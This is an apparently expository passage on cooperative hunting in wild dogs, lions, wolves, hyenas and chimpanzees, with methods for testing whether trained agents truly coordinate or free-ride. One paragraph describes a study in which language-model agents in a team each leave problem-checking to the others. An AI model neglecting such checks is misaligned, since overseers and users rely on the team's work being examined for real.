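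The dogs still gained from hunting as a pack, because they shared what they caught. In a companion paper, *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs* (2016), the same team estimated that a typical hunt, including the search, costs a dog about 0.3 megajoules (MJ), while a full meal of 3.5 kg provides 21 MJ. They assumed an average prey animal of 40 kg, which would hold about 144 MJ of edible meat. That is nearly seven full meals, so a dog that killed alone would have to leave most of it.

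Suppose all six dogs chase independently and any kill feeds them all. Each dog then eats after 64% of hunts, compared with 15.5% if it lived alone. The sixth dog raises the chance of a kill from 56.9% to 63.6%, which gives that dog an average of 0.067 × 21 = 1.4 MJ, well above the 0.3 MJ it uses hunting. A dog hunting while the other five rested would gain even more, 0.155 × 21 = 3.3 MJ. On these figures, each dog benefits from hunting whatever the others do, which makes it by-product mutualism. This calculation leaves out injuries and assumes that every dog is hungry. It also assumes prey big enough for everyone, since each dog's meal would otherwise shrink as more dogs shared the kill.

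### The same species with different prey

In the Selous Game Reserve in Tanzania, Creel and Creel watched wild dogs make 404 kills in 905 hunts. Their 1995 study, as summarised by Creel and colleagues, found that larger packs succeeded more often, were more likely to kill several animals at once, and had shorter chases. Packs with fewer than nine adults killed mostly impala, averaging 32 kg, while larger packs killed mostly wildebeest, averaging 93 kg.

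Neither baseline can predict such a switch, because both hold *h* fixed. A solo rate measured on impala is a poor guide to wildebeest, which a single dog might never bring down. If solo success is zero, the baseline is zero for any number of hunters, and a single kill exceeds it. Such a kill would show that the dogs need one another, but not that they adjust to one another, since several dogs might hold a wildebeest down by each biting wherever it could. Creel and colleagues describe a pack attacking from several angles at once to split a calf from its herd, which looks more like adjustment. But the Selous figures compare packs of different sizes, so they can't separate the benefit of such manoeuvres from the benefit of having more dogs.

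The Botswana and Selous results are compatible. Hubel and colleagues compared chases by different numbers of dogs within one pack that probably ate mostly impala, whereas the Creels compared whole packs that could choose between impala and wildebeest, which are three times as heavy. If 60% of a carcass is edible and each dog gets 3.5 kg, as the companion paper assumes, an average Selous impala is enough to fill five dogs and an average wildebeest almost sixteen. A ninth dog therefore mainly makes the meals smaller in a pack that hunts impala, but if it helps the pack kill wildebeest, every dog can eat its fill.

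Creel and colleagues then studied two Zambian ecosystems where large prey has become scarce, the Luangwa Valley and Greater Kafue. People there illegally hunt wild animals for meat, which generally reduces large species more than small ones. The researchers identified the prey at 346 kills by 56 packs and fitted 16 dogs in 13 packs with accelerometers, which record movement and effort. Average prey size did not differ across packs of one to 15 adults. Large antelope made up only 2.2% of kills by packs with nine or more adults, while in Selous wildebeest alone had made up 47%.

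After allowing for prey density and the presence of lions, Creel and colleagues found that dogs in larger packs moved farther and worked harder, the reverse of what the shorter chases in Selous had led them to expect. The effect was small, with distance and effort each rising by only about 0.05 standard deviations for a one standard deviation increase in pack size. The accelerometers also ran day and night, so they recorded more than hunting. Illegal hunting cannot explain the whole difference from Selous, because wildebeest were never common in the Luangwa Valley. The prey data are harder to dispute. A pack of nine can get a very different payoff in Zambia than in Selous, even if its members hunt in the same way.

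### Lions that coordinate and lions that split up

The lionesses that Stander watched in Etosha appear to do far better than independent hunters would. They succeeded in 2.3% of hunts when alone and 27% when hunting cooperatively, and their hunting groups averaged 3.6 animals. If lionesses in a group of that size hunted independently, about 8% of their hunts would succeed. The solo rate is uncertain because lone hunts were so rare, but it would have to be about 8.4%, nearly four times the recorded figure, for independence to explain the cooperative rate. The margin is smaller in the pride he watched most, where success across 398 hunts works out at only about 15%. Independence would explain that result if the solo rate were 4.6%.

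In most of the 486 hunts Stander analysed, some lionesses, which he called wings, circled around the prey, stalking about 320 metres on average. Others, the centres, moved about 30 metres and lay in wait. Wings usually began the attack. Centres more often caught prey that was fleeing from another lioness, and 73% of the large, fast prey died in ambushes of this kind. Centres made slightly more of the captures than wings, so judging the lionesses by distance covered would have wrongly marked the centres as free-riders.

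Each lioness had a favourite position but changed it to suit the others, a pattern that success rates alone could not have shown. Two of them, numbered 34 and 39, hunted as a pair 145 times. No. 34 usually went left while No. 39 took the centre or right. The few times No. 34 went right, No. 39 moved to the left of centre, so that the prey stayed between them. Another lioness, No. 40, kept to the right when No. 34 was in the group and hunted more often on the left when No. 34 was absent.

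The positions seem to have helped. Hunts succeeded 17% of the time when more than half the lionesses were in their preferred type of position, wing or centre, and 7% otherwise. The association remained after Stander allowed for group size, but lionesses may have found it easier to take up their usual places when the prey was already badly placed. Even so, the Etosha lionesses adjusted to one another and beat the baseline, so their hunting counts as coordination.

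Serengeti lions seem to hunt without much cooperation. Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues (2025), in *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations*, asked how large prides find enough food, since lions that walk together search much the same ground. In their models, a pride could either cooperate well enough to make up for the wasted searching or split into smaller hunting parties. Data from collared females favoured splitting. Most hunting groups were small, and the researchers found little evidence of cooperation except against Cape buffalo. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Group hunting behaviour of lions* that lions held back more often from easier prey. According to Hughes (2026), in *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions*, the data covered 12 years and the model used wildebeest as the prey, so the result applies best to prey that a lion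 can catch alone.

Searching together can greatly reduce how much food each animal gets. Fryxell, Mosser and colleagues (2007), in *Group formation stabilizes predator–prey dynamics*, modelled a tight group of *G* lions that covers no more ground than one lion would. When prey is scarce, each lion's food intake then falls to roughly 1/*G* of what it would get alone. Wildebeest herding reduces intake further, because a lion meets one herd instead of many scattered animals. With both effects included, the predicted kill rate fell from 0.674 to 0.064 wildebeest per lion per day.

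Whether group hunting appears to pay depends on the baseline. If six hunters with a solo success rate of 15% attack the same animal without coordinating, they succeed 62% of the time. If they spread out and each found its own prey, they would make 0.9 kills on average in the same time. A well-coordinated group that succeeds in 80% of its attacks therefore does better than six uncoordinated hunters attacking the same animal, but brings home less food than six hunting apart.

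### What counts as success

Biologists call the measure they use for the benefit of hunting a currency. An obvious one is food per day, which Packer, Scheel and Pusey (1990) used for Serengeti lionesses in *Why lions form groups*. When prey was scarce, females ate most if they foraged alone or in groups of five or six. When prey was abundant, group size made no significant difference to how much they ate. If food were the reason for grouping, females in prides of fewer than five should have foraged alone when prey was scarce. Instead, they usually foraged in as large a group as they could, even when this meant eating less.

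Packer, Scheel and Pusey attribute this to other benefits. Groups of mothers protect their cubs from males that would kill them, and large groups drive smaller ones out of disputed territory. The small prides' behavior looks like a mistake if we count only food. Someone who judges trained agents only by captures can make the same error if the agents are also rewarded for something else, such as staying close together or guarding an area.

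Food per day also doesn't account for the work needed to get it. In Selous, the Creels found that larger packs obtained more food per dog for each kilometre of hunting. In *Achilles' heel of sociality revealed by energetic poverty trap in cursorial hunters*, Rasmussen, Gusset and colleagues used data from 22 wild dog packs to model energy gained minus energy spent, per unit of time. This net rate rose quickly up to a pack size of five, peaked at ten and then declined. Larger packs caught prey more easily and chased it over shorter distances, but they also spent more time foraging.

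Whether a dog does better in a pack or alone can depend on the measure used. In an invented example, a lone dog eats 3 kg a day after travelling 10 km, and a dog in a pack eats 3.5 kg after travelling 14 km. The pack dog eats more per day, but the lone dog gets 0.30 kg per kilometre and the pack dog only 0.25 kg. If meat provides 6 MJ per kilogram, the pack dog gains an extra 3 MJ for an extra 4 km, so its net energy is higher only if travelling uses less than 0.75 MJ per kilometre.

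Estimates of the energy a wild dog uses to travel differ enough to change whether the pack or the lone dog does better. In their energy paper, Hubel and colleagues estimated that a dog uses about 0.11 MJ per kilometre when walking or trotting and about four times as much in a chase. At those rates, the pack would be the better choice. Gorman and colleagues had earlier attributed 10.8 MJ a day to three and a half hours of hunting, but Hubel and colleagues calculated only 1.4 MJ for the same period from the dogs' body weight and speed. If dogs used eight times Hubel's walking figure for every kilometre, the lone dog would do better. The estimates also affect how vulnerable the dogs seem to theft. On Gorman's figures, losing a quarter of their kills to thieves would force them to hunt for more than 12 hours a day, whereas Hubel and colleagues found that they had a comfortable margin.

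### Measuring trained agents against the baseline

A designer can measure solo success directly, which field biologists rarely manage, by testing each agent alone in the same arena, with the same prey, starting positions and time limit as the team. This test isn't enough by itself, because an agent trained in a team may have learned to wait for a partner. It may catch almost nothing alone, making the baseline so low that any team beats it. The Etosha lionesses almost never hunted alone and may have been poor solo hunters for a similar reason. It is therefore worth calculating a second baseline from separate agents trained to hunt alone. If a team beats only the lower baseline, the result shows that its members depend on company, but not that teamwork achieves more than good solo hunters would.

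The next step is to choose the formula that fits the task. The at-least-one baseline fits episodes that end with the first capture. If an episode continues and every capture counts, the comparison is between the group's average number of captures and the sum of the agents' solo averages. When the agents could have spread out to search, running them in separate copies of the arena for the same number of steps and adding up their catches gives an additional baseline.

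Neither formula accounts for prey that flees from one hunter into another. Researchers can measure this effect by placing several solo-trained agents in one arena where none can observe the others. These agents can't adjust to one another, so if they succeed more often than the formula predicts, the extra success comes from crowding the prey. Some simulated predators do exceed the independence baseline, but a team that only matches this blind group has not shown that its members coordinate.

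The comparison needs enough episodes. If three agents have solo success rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one succeeds when they act independently is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 66.4%. If the team succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so we can't tell whether it beats that baseline. If the team still succeeds 70% of the time over 2,000 episodes, and each solo rate is also measured over 2,000, the difference of 3.6 points has a margin of error of about 2.7, which is enough to conclude that the team is better. The designer should also compare success per step and subtract any penalty for effort, because a team may catch more only by running for longer.

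Even a clear team result may not show what each member is doing. If six agents each have a solo success rate of 15.5% and hunt independently, the baseline chance that at least one succeeds is 63.6%. Four of them might coordinate well enough to raise their success rate from the four-agent baseline of 49% to the same 63.6% while the other two stand still. Only a record of each agent's effort would show that two did nothing.

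## Measure effort to find free-riders: wolves and lions

MacNulty, Smith and colleagues point out in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk* (2012) that in most studies of carnivores, hunting success peaks in groups of two to five and then stays level or falls as groups grow. The extra animals may be free-riding, but success can also level off when every animal is hunting as hard as it can.

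One possible reason is that some prey are too strong or fast to catch. Suppose one elk in three is weak enough to kill, and each wolf has an even chance of killing such an elk. If wolves acted independently, one wolf would succeed in 17% of hunts, two in 25%, four in 31% and eight in 33%, so success would barely rise after the fourth wolf. Real hunts may come close to this. MacNulty, Stahler and Smith report in *Understanding the Limits to Wolf Hunting Ability* that wolves mainly kill young, old and debilitated animals, and cannot catch most of the prey population. On Isle Royale, researchers in small aircraft saw most moose escape unhurt, even when more than a dozen wolves had cornered them.

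Hunters may also get in each other's way. In experiments that MacNulty and colleagues cite, groups of more than four foraging robots lost time to collisions. Among animals, a few inept members might spoil the hunt for the rest. Each explanation implies something different about individual hunters.

| Why success levels off | What to expect of each hunter as the group grows |
|---|---|
| Withheld effort | It does less, especially when the work is dangerous or its partners are skilled |
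| Inept members | It achieves less when its partners are poor hunters |
| Crowding | It keeps trying but takes longer to finish |
| Natural ceiling | It tries as hard as before |

Hunters that take turns would also do less in any one hunt, but over many hunts each would do its share.

Group success cannot separate these cases, and it is also a poor guide to the payoffs. The joining condition depends on the success rate when *n* animals actually hunt, but field data usually give the rate when *n* animals appear to take part. Suppose four working wolves succeed in 33% of hunts and six would succeed in 42%, but two wolves in every group of six hang back. An observer would record 33% for both group sizes and wrongly conclude that two more working wolves would not raise the success rate, although they would raise it by nine percentage points.

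The animals' choice of prey also affects the figures. Tallian, MacNulty and colleagues (2014), in *Group size effects of a dangerous prey species on predator attack decision*, found that wolves were over four times more likely to attack bison herds containing cows and calves than groups of bulls, and that an attack was over 28 times more likely to succeed if the wolves targeted a calf. A success rate averaged over all attacks therefore applies only to the bison that wolves chose to attack, and would be far too high for bison picked at random.

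### What individual wolves did when hunting elk

Biologists began reintroducing wolves to Yellowstone National Park in 1995. Observers could watch them hunt across open grassland in the north of the park. Between 1995 and 2003, MacNulty and colleagues recorded 469 encounters between wolves and elk, and could recognise 94 of the wolves by their radio collars, coats or build.

They divided each hunt into three tasks, with the risk of being kicked, trampled or stabbed by antlers rising at each step:

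- **Attacking:** going from approaching the elk to running or lunging at them.
- **Selecting:** going on to chase a single elk.
- **Killing:** going from that chase to biting and holding the elk.

A wolf performed a task if it made the step, and a group succeeded if at least one member did. Group size was the number of wolves engaged in the previous stage, so a wolf resting nearby did not count.

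To find where group success levelled off, MacNulty and colleagues fitted lines that could bend at any group size from two to nine. The best fit had a bend at four wolves for attacking and killing and at three for selecting. Below the bend, each additional wolf raised the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 44%. Above it, extra wolves had no detectable effect, whether the elk herd was large or small. The bend is uncertain, because for killing, a bend anywhere from two to six wolves was plausible, and a flat line with no effect of group size fitted almost as well.

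The records of individual wolves showed a clearer change. After adjusting for age and body weight, the odds that a wolf attacked fell by about 12% with each extra companion. The odds of selecting an elk fell by about 16% with each companion beyond three wolves, and the odds of killing one fell by about 34% with each companion beyond four. The drop for killing was reliably steeper than the other two, as we would expect if wolves were avoiding danger. A natural ceiling alone would not produce this steeper drop, because several wolves can bite the same elk and each could keep trying.

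In large groups, breeding wolves, which had pups to feed, kept attacking and killing more than non-breeders did, and age did not explain the difference. Under the joining condition, a wolf that gains more from the same meat should accept more risk to get it. Crowding should hamper both equally, but breeders usually lead hunts, so they might reach the elk first and leave the others no room.

MacNulty and colleagues also estimated how good each wolf's companions were, using earlier findings about age, sex, weight and hunting ability. Wolves' performance in attacking and selecting elk fell faster in competent groups. This fits free-riding, since a wolf can contribute less to a group that will probably succeed without it. If inept members had caused the decline, we would expect the opposite. Performance in killing tended to fall faster in less competent groups, which hints that poor hunters do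 get in the way around a struggling elk. That result could be due to chance, as it is based on 34 wolves in 45 encounters.

The evidence against crowding is weaker. If wolves were obstructing one another, larger groups should have taken longer to complete each task. MacNulty and colleagues found no reliable increase, but their best estimates leaned towards longer times, so they could have missed a modest effect.

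The wolves seem unlikely to have taken turns within a day. A wolf that had already performed a task was more likely to perform it again later that day, with odds about three times higher for attacking and two and a half times higher for selecting. The estimate for killing was even higher but very uncertain. The samples were small, and wolves could have alternated from one day to the next.

Together these patterns make a good case that wolves held back. The score is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because a wolf that lunged at an elk and missed counted the same as one that trotted behind. MacNulty and colleagues also conclude that holding back caused success to level off, which is harder to show. If most elk can outrun or fight off any number of wolves, a fifth wolf adds little however hard it tries, so it does better to stay out of danger. That limit would both flatten the success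 curve and give wolves a reason to hold back. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to get the fifth wolf to try harder and see whether the pack succeeded more often.

### Bison and the independence baseline

If wolves hold back when a few of them can make the kill, they should hold back less against prey that a few cannot easily kill. Bison are larger and more aggressive than elk. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, used the same method to analyse 239 encounters. A lone wolf that had begun an attack had a 0.01 chance of capturing an adult bison, compared with 0.14 for an adult elk. Capture success rose with group size up to about 11 wolves, though the levelling-off point could plausibly be anywhere from nine to 13. A straight line with no levelling off fitted the data nearly as well.

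Success at the earlier task, starting an attack on the bison, levelled off at only four wolves. A lone wolf started an attack in about 15% of encounters. So with the same prey, success levelled off at a smaller group size for the task that one wolf could sometimes manage than for the task that it almost never could. This agrees with Packer and Ruttan's prediction that animals cooperate more when solo success is low. But MacNulty and colleagues had no scores for individual wolves. They inferred the extra cooperation from group success, which could have kept rising up to 11 wolves even if some were holding back.

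Neither wolf paper compares the packs with the independence baseline, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. It starts from one wolf's success rate and raises the odds of success for each added wolf, by 44% when hunting elk and 40% when hunting bison. The last column gives the at-least-one baseline for the same number of wolves.

| Prey and group size | One wolf | Group, estimated from the fitted curve | Independent wolves |
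|---|---|---|---|
| Elk, 4 wolves | 14% | 33% | 45% |
| Bison, 11 wolves | 1% | 23% | 10% |

Eleven wolves appear to capture bison about twice as often as independent wolves would, while four wolves capture elk less often than independent wolves would. Both differences are uncertain. The advantage against bison would disappear if each added wolf raised the odds of capture by 28% instead of 40%, which is about one standard error lower. An error of similar size in the other direction would remove the shortfall for elk.

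The shortfall for elk may also come from the baseline. If only a third of elk can be caught, a lone wolf that succeeds in 14% of all its elk hunts must catch 42% of the catchable ones. Four independent wolves would then succeed in only about 30% of hunts, slightly less than the estimated 33% for real groups. The same adjustment hardly changes the figure for bison. So the elk result is not good evidence that wolves in groups of four interfere with one another or hold back.

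The elk figures are for kills, but the bison figures are for captures, and captured bison often escaped. MacNulty and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because killing a bison probably takes more wolves than capturing one. The 14% for elk covers only the last stage of the hunt. In their article on the limits to wolf hunting, MacNulty, Stahler and Smith put a lone wolf's overall chance of killing an adult elk at about 2%.

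On the fitted curve for bison, a second wolf raises the chance of a capture by only 0.4 percentage points, while the eleventh raises it by about five. Part of this difference comes from the statistical model, whose curve starts shallow when success is rare. If the pattern is real, though, attacking a bison is worthwhile only when many other wolves attack too, as in a stag hunt. Because a lone wolf rarely succeeds, later wolves have room to improve the odds, but the first few have little reason to start. MacNulty and colleagues suspect that even large packs avoid bison where safer prey is available.

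Wolves that often hang back may still matter to the pack later. Barber-Meyer, Mech and colleagues (2016), in *Differential wolf-pack-size persistence and the role of risk when hunting dangerous prey*, found that three Minnesota packs living mainly on moose averaged 8.2 wolves, compared with 5.1 in packs living mainly on deer. They suggest that dangerous prey injures hunters often enough for a pack to need substitutes, and that habitual free-riders would work harder when the main hunters are hurt. Nobody had tested this. If it is true, measuring effort only while the main hunters are healthy would make the reserves look useless.

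### Lions that refrain and hyenas that stay back

Lions provided earlier evidence about individual effort. Scheel and Packer measured how each lion behaved in 64 group hunts of four prey species in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that its behaviour belonged to each of three strategies:

- **Refraining:** the lion did not take part.
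- **Conforming:** the lion took part in a group whose members all behaved alike.
- **Pursuing:** the lion took part in a group whose members behaved differently from one another.

Males refrained more and pursued less than females. Lions also held back more from easier prey, as the joining condition predicts. Scheel and Packer found that, of the explanations they considered, cheating fitted the refraining best, but they saw too few kills to test whether refraining lowered the group's success. Some lions that keep still may be lying in ambush rather than refraining, as lionesses did in Etosha.

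Free-riding can be easier to see among spotted hyenas because the dangerous act is distinct. Hyenas mob lions by approaching them in a tight group, and can drive them off a carcass. Lions weigh more than twice as much as hyenas and kill many of them. In *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action*, Montgomery, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) analysed 344 mobs in Kenya's Maasai Mara, recording which of the hyenas present joined in. Hyenas took 33% of their opportunities to join. On average, about 14 were present at each mob and fewer than five joined.

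The hyenas that joined tended to have less to fear or more to gain. Females, which are larger than males, mobbed more often, as did hyenas in their prime and high-ranking males. Females were also more likely to join when more of the participants were their relatives or frequent companions. Danger seemed to matter more than food in whether a mob formed. Mobs were more likely when many hyenas were present and no male lion was, but the size and freshness of the carcass made no clear difference. Individual hyenas joined less often at hippo and elephant carcasses, which last for days, so a hyena could wait and still eat.

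Joining a mob did bring a small reward. After adjusting for age and rank, Montgomery and colleagues found that participants had 1.75 times the odds of feeding in the five minutes after a mob compared with non-participants. Over the whole session, joining made no detectable difference to whether a hyena fed. Early access could still be valuable because hyenas eat very fast, but the researchers recorded only whether each animal fed, not how much it ate.

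Hyenas that stayed back and ate later benefited from risks that others had taken. But if five of the 14 were enough to drive off a lion, the other nine would have taken the same risk for nothing by joining. Participation rates show who takes the risks, but to judge whether the group loses when some animals stay back, we also need to know what those animals would have added.

### Recording effort in trained agents

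A designer can log every action and, unlike Yellowstone's biologists, can make the extra hunters work. The first step is to define effort by what the agent loses or risks, such as an energy penalty, exposure to damage or time taken from other rewards. Distance travelled would understate the effort of an agent lying in ambush. Where hunters must surround the prey, as in the hunts Boza and Számadó had in mind, holding a position should count as taking part.

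For agents built from language models, the relevant effort may be checking the team's work for problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to the others, as one way a cooperative team can become misaligned even though each agent has had alignment training. It concludes that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent this.

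Captures are a poor measure of effort. If an episode ends at the first capture, six identical agents working at full effort will each make only about a sixth of the captures. The log should also cover every agent and every stage of the task. Creel and colleagues measured wild dogs' effort with 40 acceleration readings a second, but collared only one dog per pack at a time. They could therefore test whether a typical dog works harder in a larger pack, but not whether one dog works less than others in its pack.

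The wolf study suggests three comparisons:

- **Group size:** Keep the prey the same and add agents one at a time. Free-riding should reduce effort per agent, most of all in the costliest stage.
- **Task difficulty:** Keep the group the same and change the prey. Agents that are free-riding should do more when the others are unlikely to succeed without them, provided that their help makes enough difference to repay the cost.
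- **Partners' skill:** Replace an agent's partners with better or worse ones. A free-rider should do less beside skilled partners, whereas an agent hampered by clumsy partners should achieve more beside skilled ones.

These patterns don't always hold. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* reports the opposite effect of group size in a small fish. An agent may also be idle because it has no room to act. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that physical constraints of the work or the environment can keep some group members inactive. It therefore helps to log collisions, blocked moves and how long each stage takes.

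The designer should measure the group's total effort as well as the average. If agents in pairs work 90% of the time and agents in groups of six work only 60% of the time, total effort still doubles, from the equivalent of 1.8 full-time agents to 3.6. If the larger groups succeed no more often, withheld effort cannot be the whole explanation, and much of the extra work must be wasted because of crowding or a natural limit on success.

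A designer can help settle the matter by running groups of every size with agents programmed always to pursue the prey, and measuring how much each additional hunter adds when none can hold back. If these groups' success also levels off at four agents, the task or crowding sets the limit, and idle agents beyond the fourth reduce the group's success little. If it keeps rising while the trained group's success stays flat, the trained agents may be holding back, and the designer should be able to identify which ones from the effort log. The programmed agents need to be about as skilled as the trained ones, since clumsy pursuers could crowd one another and make the limit look lower than it is.

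Finally, an agent trained only in groups of six may keep the same habits when the group shrinks to two, even if working harder would now earn it more reward. To see how the reward rule affects effort, the designer therefore has to train separate groups at each size. The training also has to be repeated several times, because chance early in learning can decide which agent ends up doing the work.

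## See who eats: how chimpanzees and hyenas divide a kill

The joining condition assumed that every animal present gets an equal share of the kill, whether or not it hunted. Real animals rarely divide a carcass that way. In some populations hunters eat more, and in others high-ranking animals or the carcass owner's allies do. The division determines how much meat an animal loses by staying out of the hunt, so it serves the same function as a reward rule for trained agents.

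### Gombe, where a chimpanzee can hunt alone

In the early 1970s, many scientists believed that chimpanzees cooperated to corner their prey. Busse questioned this in *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?* (1978), using 64 hunts of red colobus monkeys at Gombe in Tanzania. Lone males succeeded in 6 of 19 hunts (32%) and groups in 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two males hunting independently at the solo rate would succeed 53% of the time, so even if every group had been a pair, independent hunting would account for nearly all of the groups' success.

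Chimpanzees at Gombe also competed for the meat. Ten times, a successful hunter immediately fled with its kill. An old, low-ranking male named Mike seized the carcass at all five hunts he attended. Two males who caught monkeys while alone ate them in silence and did not try to attract company.

Busse also found that each chimpanzee's chance of making a kill fell as the group grew. But a chimpanzee might also get meat from a monkey that another had caught, so finding out whether joining a group left it with less to eat required a record of who ate.

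For his 1994 study, Boesch compared the gains of hunters with those of latecomers and of bystanders, who were present but took no part. According to a later summary by Boesch and colleagues, hunters at Taï gained most in groups of three to five, and in groups of three or four they gained significantly more than bystanders. At Gombe, bystanders gained as much as hunters, and more than hunters in groups of five. Hunting in a group therefore met both of Boesch's conditions at Taï, but at Gombe a chimpanzee had no reason to hunt if others were already hunting.

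Boesch traces the difference to the forest. Colobus monkeys at Taï live 40 to 50 metres up in a continuous canopy and can flee in any direction. The trees at Gombe are only about 15 metres high and give the monkeys few escape routes. By his account, a lone hunter at Gombe succeeds in every second attempt and makes the capture within four minutes, more than five times as quickly as a lone hunter at Taï. Busse found a lower success rate for solo hunts, but 19 hunts are too few to rule out a true rate of one half. Chimpanzees hunted alone in 64% of the Gombe hunts that Boesch tabulated and in 16% of those at Taï.

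At Taï, hunters who don't try to make the catch also get meat. In 248 hunts, 40% of the hunters' moves were driving, in which a chimpanzee keeps the monkeys moving in one direction without trying to catch up with them. If only the catcher ate, drivers would get nothing for their effort. According to Boesch, the hunters whose roles contribute most to the capture get the largest shares.

Other populations divide meat differently. Boesch and colleagues report that high-ranking chimpanzees get the most meat at Gombe, by begging or theft. Dominant males at Mahale, also in Tanzania, take control of most carcasses and favour their allies, while owners at Ngogo in Uganda share with males who support them in conflicts. Boesch and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees have to favour hunters where hunting is difficult, or group hunting would collapse, but can use meat for other purposes where hunting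 is easy.

Four populations are weak evidence for that idea, especially since they differ in more than their trees. Some researchers at Gombe and Ngogo counted every male present as a hunter, so their data can't be used to compare hunters with bystanders. The reasoning is also incomplete, because even if a group needs its hunters fed, the chimpanzee holding the carcass still needs its own reason to feed them.

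### Taï twenty years later

For *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018) watched 143 hunts by two other Taï groups between 2013 and 2015, with about one observer for every three chimpanzees. They counted a chimpanzee as a hunter only if it climbed to the monkeys' height and approached or chased them. Single hunters succeeded 16% of the time and groups 61%.

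The average group had about 3.4 hunters, who would succeed in roughly 45% of hunts if they acted independently. The groups seem to have done better than that, but the solo success rate comes from only about 20 hunts, and a true rate of 24% would explain the groups' success without any coordination. Chimpanzees may also leave a companion to hunt alone when the prospects look poor.

Samuni and colleagues knew who hunted, who begged and who got meat in 53 successful chimpanzee hunts. They excluded the catchers, who always ate. Among the other chimpanzees that begged, 97% of those that had hunted received a share, compared with 70% of bystanders. Taking part in the hunt predicted access to meat better than anything else they tested. Older animals were also more likely to get meat, but dominance rank made no detectable difference. More beggars succeeded when the prey was large or fruit was scarce.

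We can use these figures to estimate how much of the incentive to hunt comes from how the meat is divided. Their statistical model implies that each additional hunter raised the odds of a capture by about 85%. Suppose two chimpanzees hunt with a success rate of 50%. A third hunter would raise it to 65%. If the third chimpanzee stays out and begs, it eats after 0.5 × 0.70 = 35% of hunts. If it joins, it eats after 0.65 × 0.97 = 63%.

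If hunters and bystanders had the same 70% chance of a share, joining would raise an animal's chance of eating only from 35% to 45%. Most of the actual gain therefore comes from hunters' higher chance of a share, and the rest from extra captures. This assumes that joining causes both, which the data can't establish.

Samuni and colleagues recorded whether an animal got a share but not how much it ate, and the benefit of group hunting depends on which is measured. If a lone Taï hunter keeps its whole catch, it averages 0.16 monkeys per hunt. In a group of 3.4 that succeeds 61% of the time and divides one monkey equally, each hunter averages 0.18, even if bystanders get nothing. Joining a group therefore adds little to the amount of meat a hunter can expect, but it raises the hunter's chance of eating any meat from 16% to about 60%.

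Tennie, Mundry and Gilby (2009) argue that the chance of getting even a scrap of meat may be what matters. Carnivores get nearly all their energy from meat, so calories are a sensible measure of a hunt's value to them, but chimpanzees live mainly on plants. Under the "meat-scrap hypothesis", even a small piece is worth having for nutrients that the rest of the diet lacks. Tennie et al. (2014), in *Why do chimpanzees hunt?*, point out that larger hunting parties at Gombe and Ngogo did not get more meat per head, contrary to what Boesch found at Taï. Chimpanzees at Gombe and Ngogo could still gain by hunting together if scraps are valuable enough.

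### Why hunters might get more

Chimpanzees that have meat may share it to reward those who helped with the hunt. They may instead give it to whoever is closest or begs hardest, and hunters may tend to do both. John, Duguid and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda, reported in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*.

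They tested 13 chimpanzees in eight groups of three. Half a watermelon or papaya lay on a platform outside the enclosure. In some trials, one animal could pull it in with a single rope. In others, the ends of the rope were about three metres apart, so two animals had to pull at once while the third was free to watch. They called the puller that reached the fruit first the "captor" and the other the "helper". Each group had six trials of each kind.

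Captors spent about 83% of the trial feeding, whether or not they had needed help. Of the other two, the animal closer to the food at the moment of capture fed for longer, and helping made no detectable difference. Helpers begged for more of the trial than bystanders, and animals that begged more tended to feed more, though that link could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with pairs, which varied how far away the second animal was, also found that closeness mattered and helping did not.

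This result counts against the idea that chimpanzees reward labour, because these captors could not have got the fruit without their helpers. But with 13 animals and 43 successful joint trials, John and colleagues could have missed a modest preference for helpers. Conditions also differ in the wild, where a captor faces a larger crowd and raw meat takes longer to eat than fruit, which leaves more time for begging. John and colleagues also describe an experiment in which chimpanzees more often delivered food to a partner that had unlocked a door to give them that choice, especially if the partner had given up food to do it. This suggests that chimpanzees can return a favour, at least when none of them is holding the food yet.

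Samuni and colleagues thought closeness to the carcass was an unlikely explanation. Hunters at Taï are often spread over some 50 metres in different trees, while bystanders follow on the ground and can reach a fallen monkey quickly. John and colleagues reply that Samuni's team did not include this distance in their analysis.

The evidence on begging also conflicts. In a 2006 study at Gombe, summarised by John and colleagues, Ian Gilby found that sharing depended mainly on begging, and that beggars slowed the meat owner's feeding. Giving some meat away may therefore let the owner eat the rest in peace. At Taï, hunters and bystanders harassed owners equally often, in 18% of begging bouts. Hunters begged for an average of 77 seconds and bystanders for 121, but the difference was not statistically significant.

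The two sites' figures aren't directly comparable, because Gilby counted begging as harassment when the beggar touched the owner or the meat, while Samuni and colleagues counted it when the owner changed posture or stopped feeding normally. Begging time is also a doubtful measure of effort. A bout ended when the beggar got meat, so a hunter that begged hard and succeeded at once would have a short begging time.

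Friendship is harder to rule out, because owners of meat may favour allies who also hunt with them, and some sharing may bring a return much later. *Wild Chimpanzees Exchange Meat for Sex on a Long-Term Basis* reports that females copulated more often with males who had shared meat with them over 22 months. However, *Economic Profitability of Social Predation Among Wild Chimpanzees* (Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham, 2008) found that at Kanyawara in Uganda, the presence of preferred partners or sexually receptive females did not make a hunt more likely. Social ties could therefore influence who eats even if they are not why males hunt.

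The explanations have different consequences for free-riding.

| Why hunters eat more | Does an animal lose meat by staying out? |
|---|---|
| The owner rewards those who hunted | Yes |
| The closest animals eat first | Only if hunting would have brought it closer |
| The hardest beggars eat most | Only if hunting makes it beg harder |
| The owner favours friends, who also tend to hunt | No, unless it makes friends by hunting |

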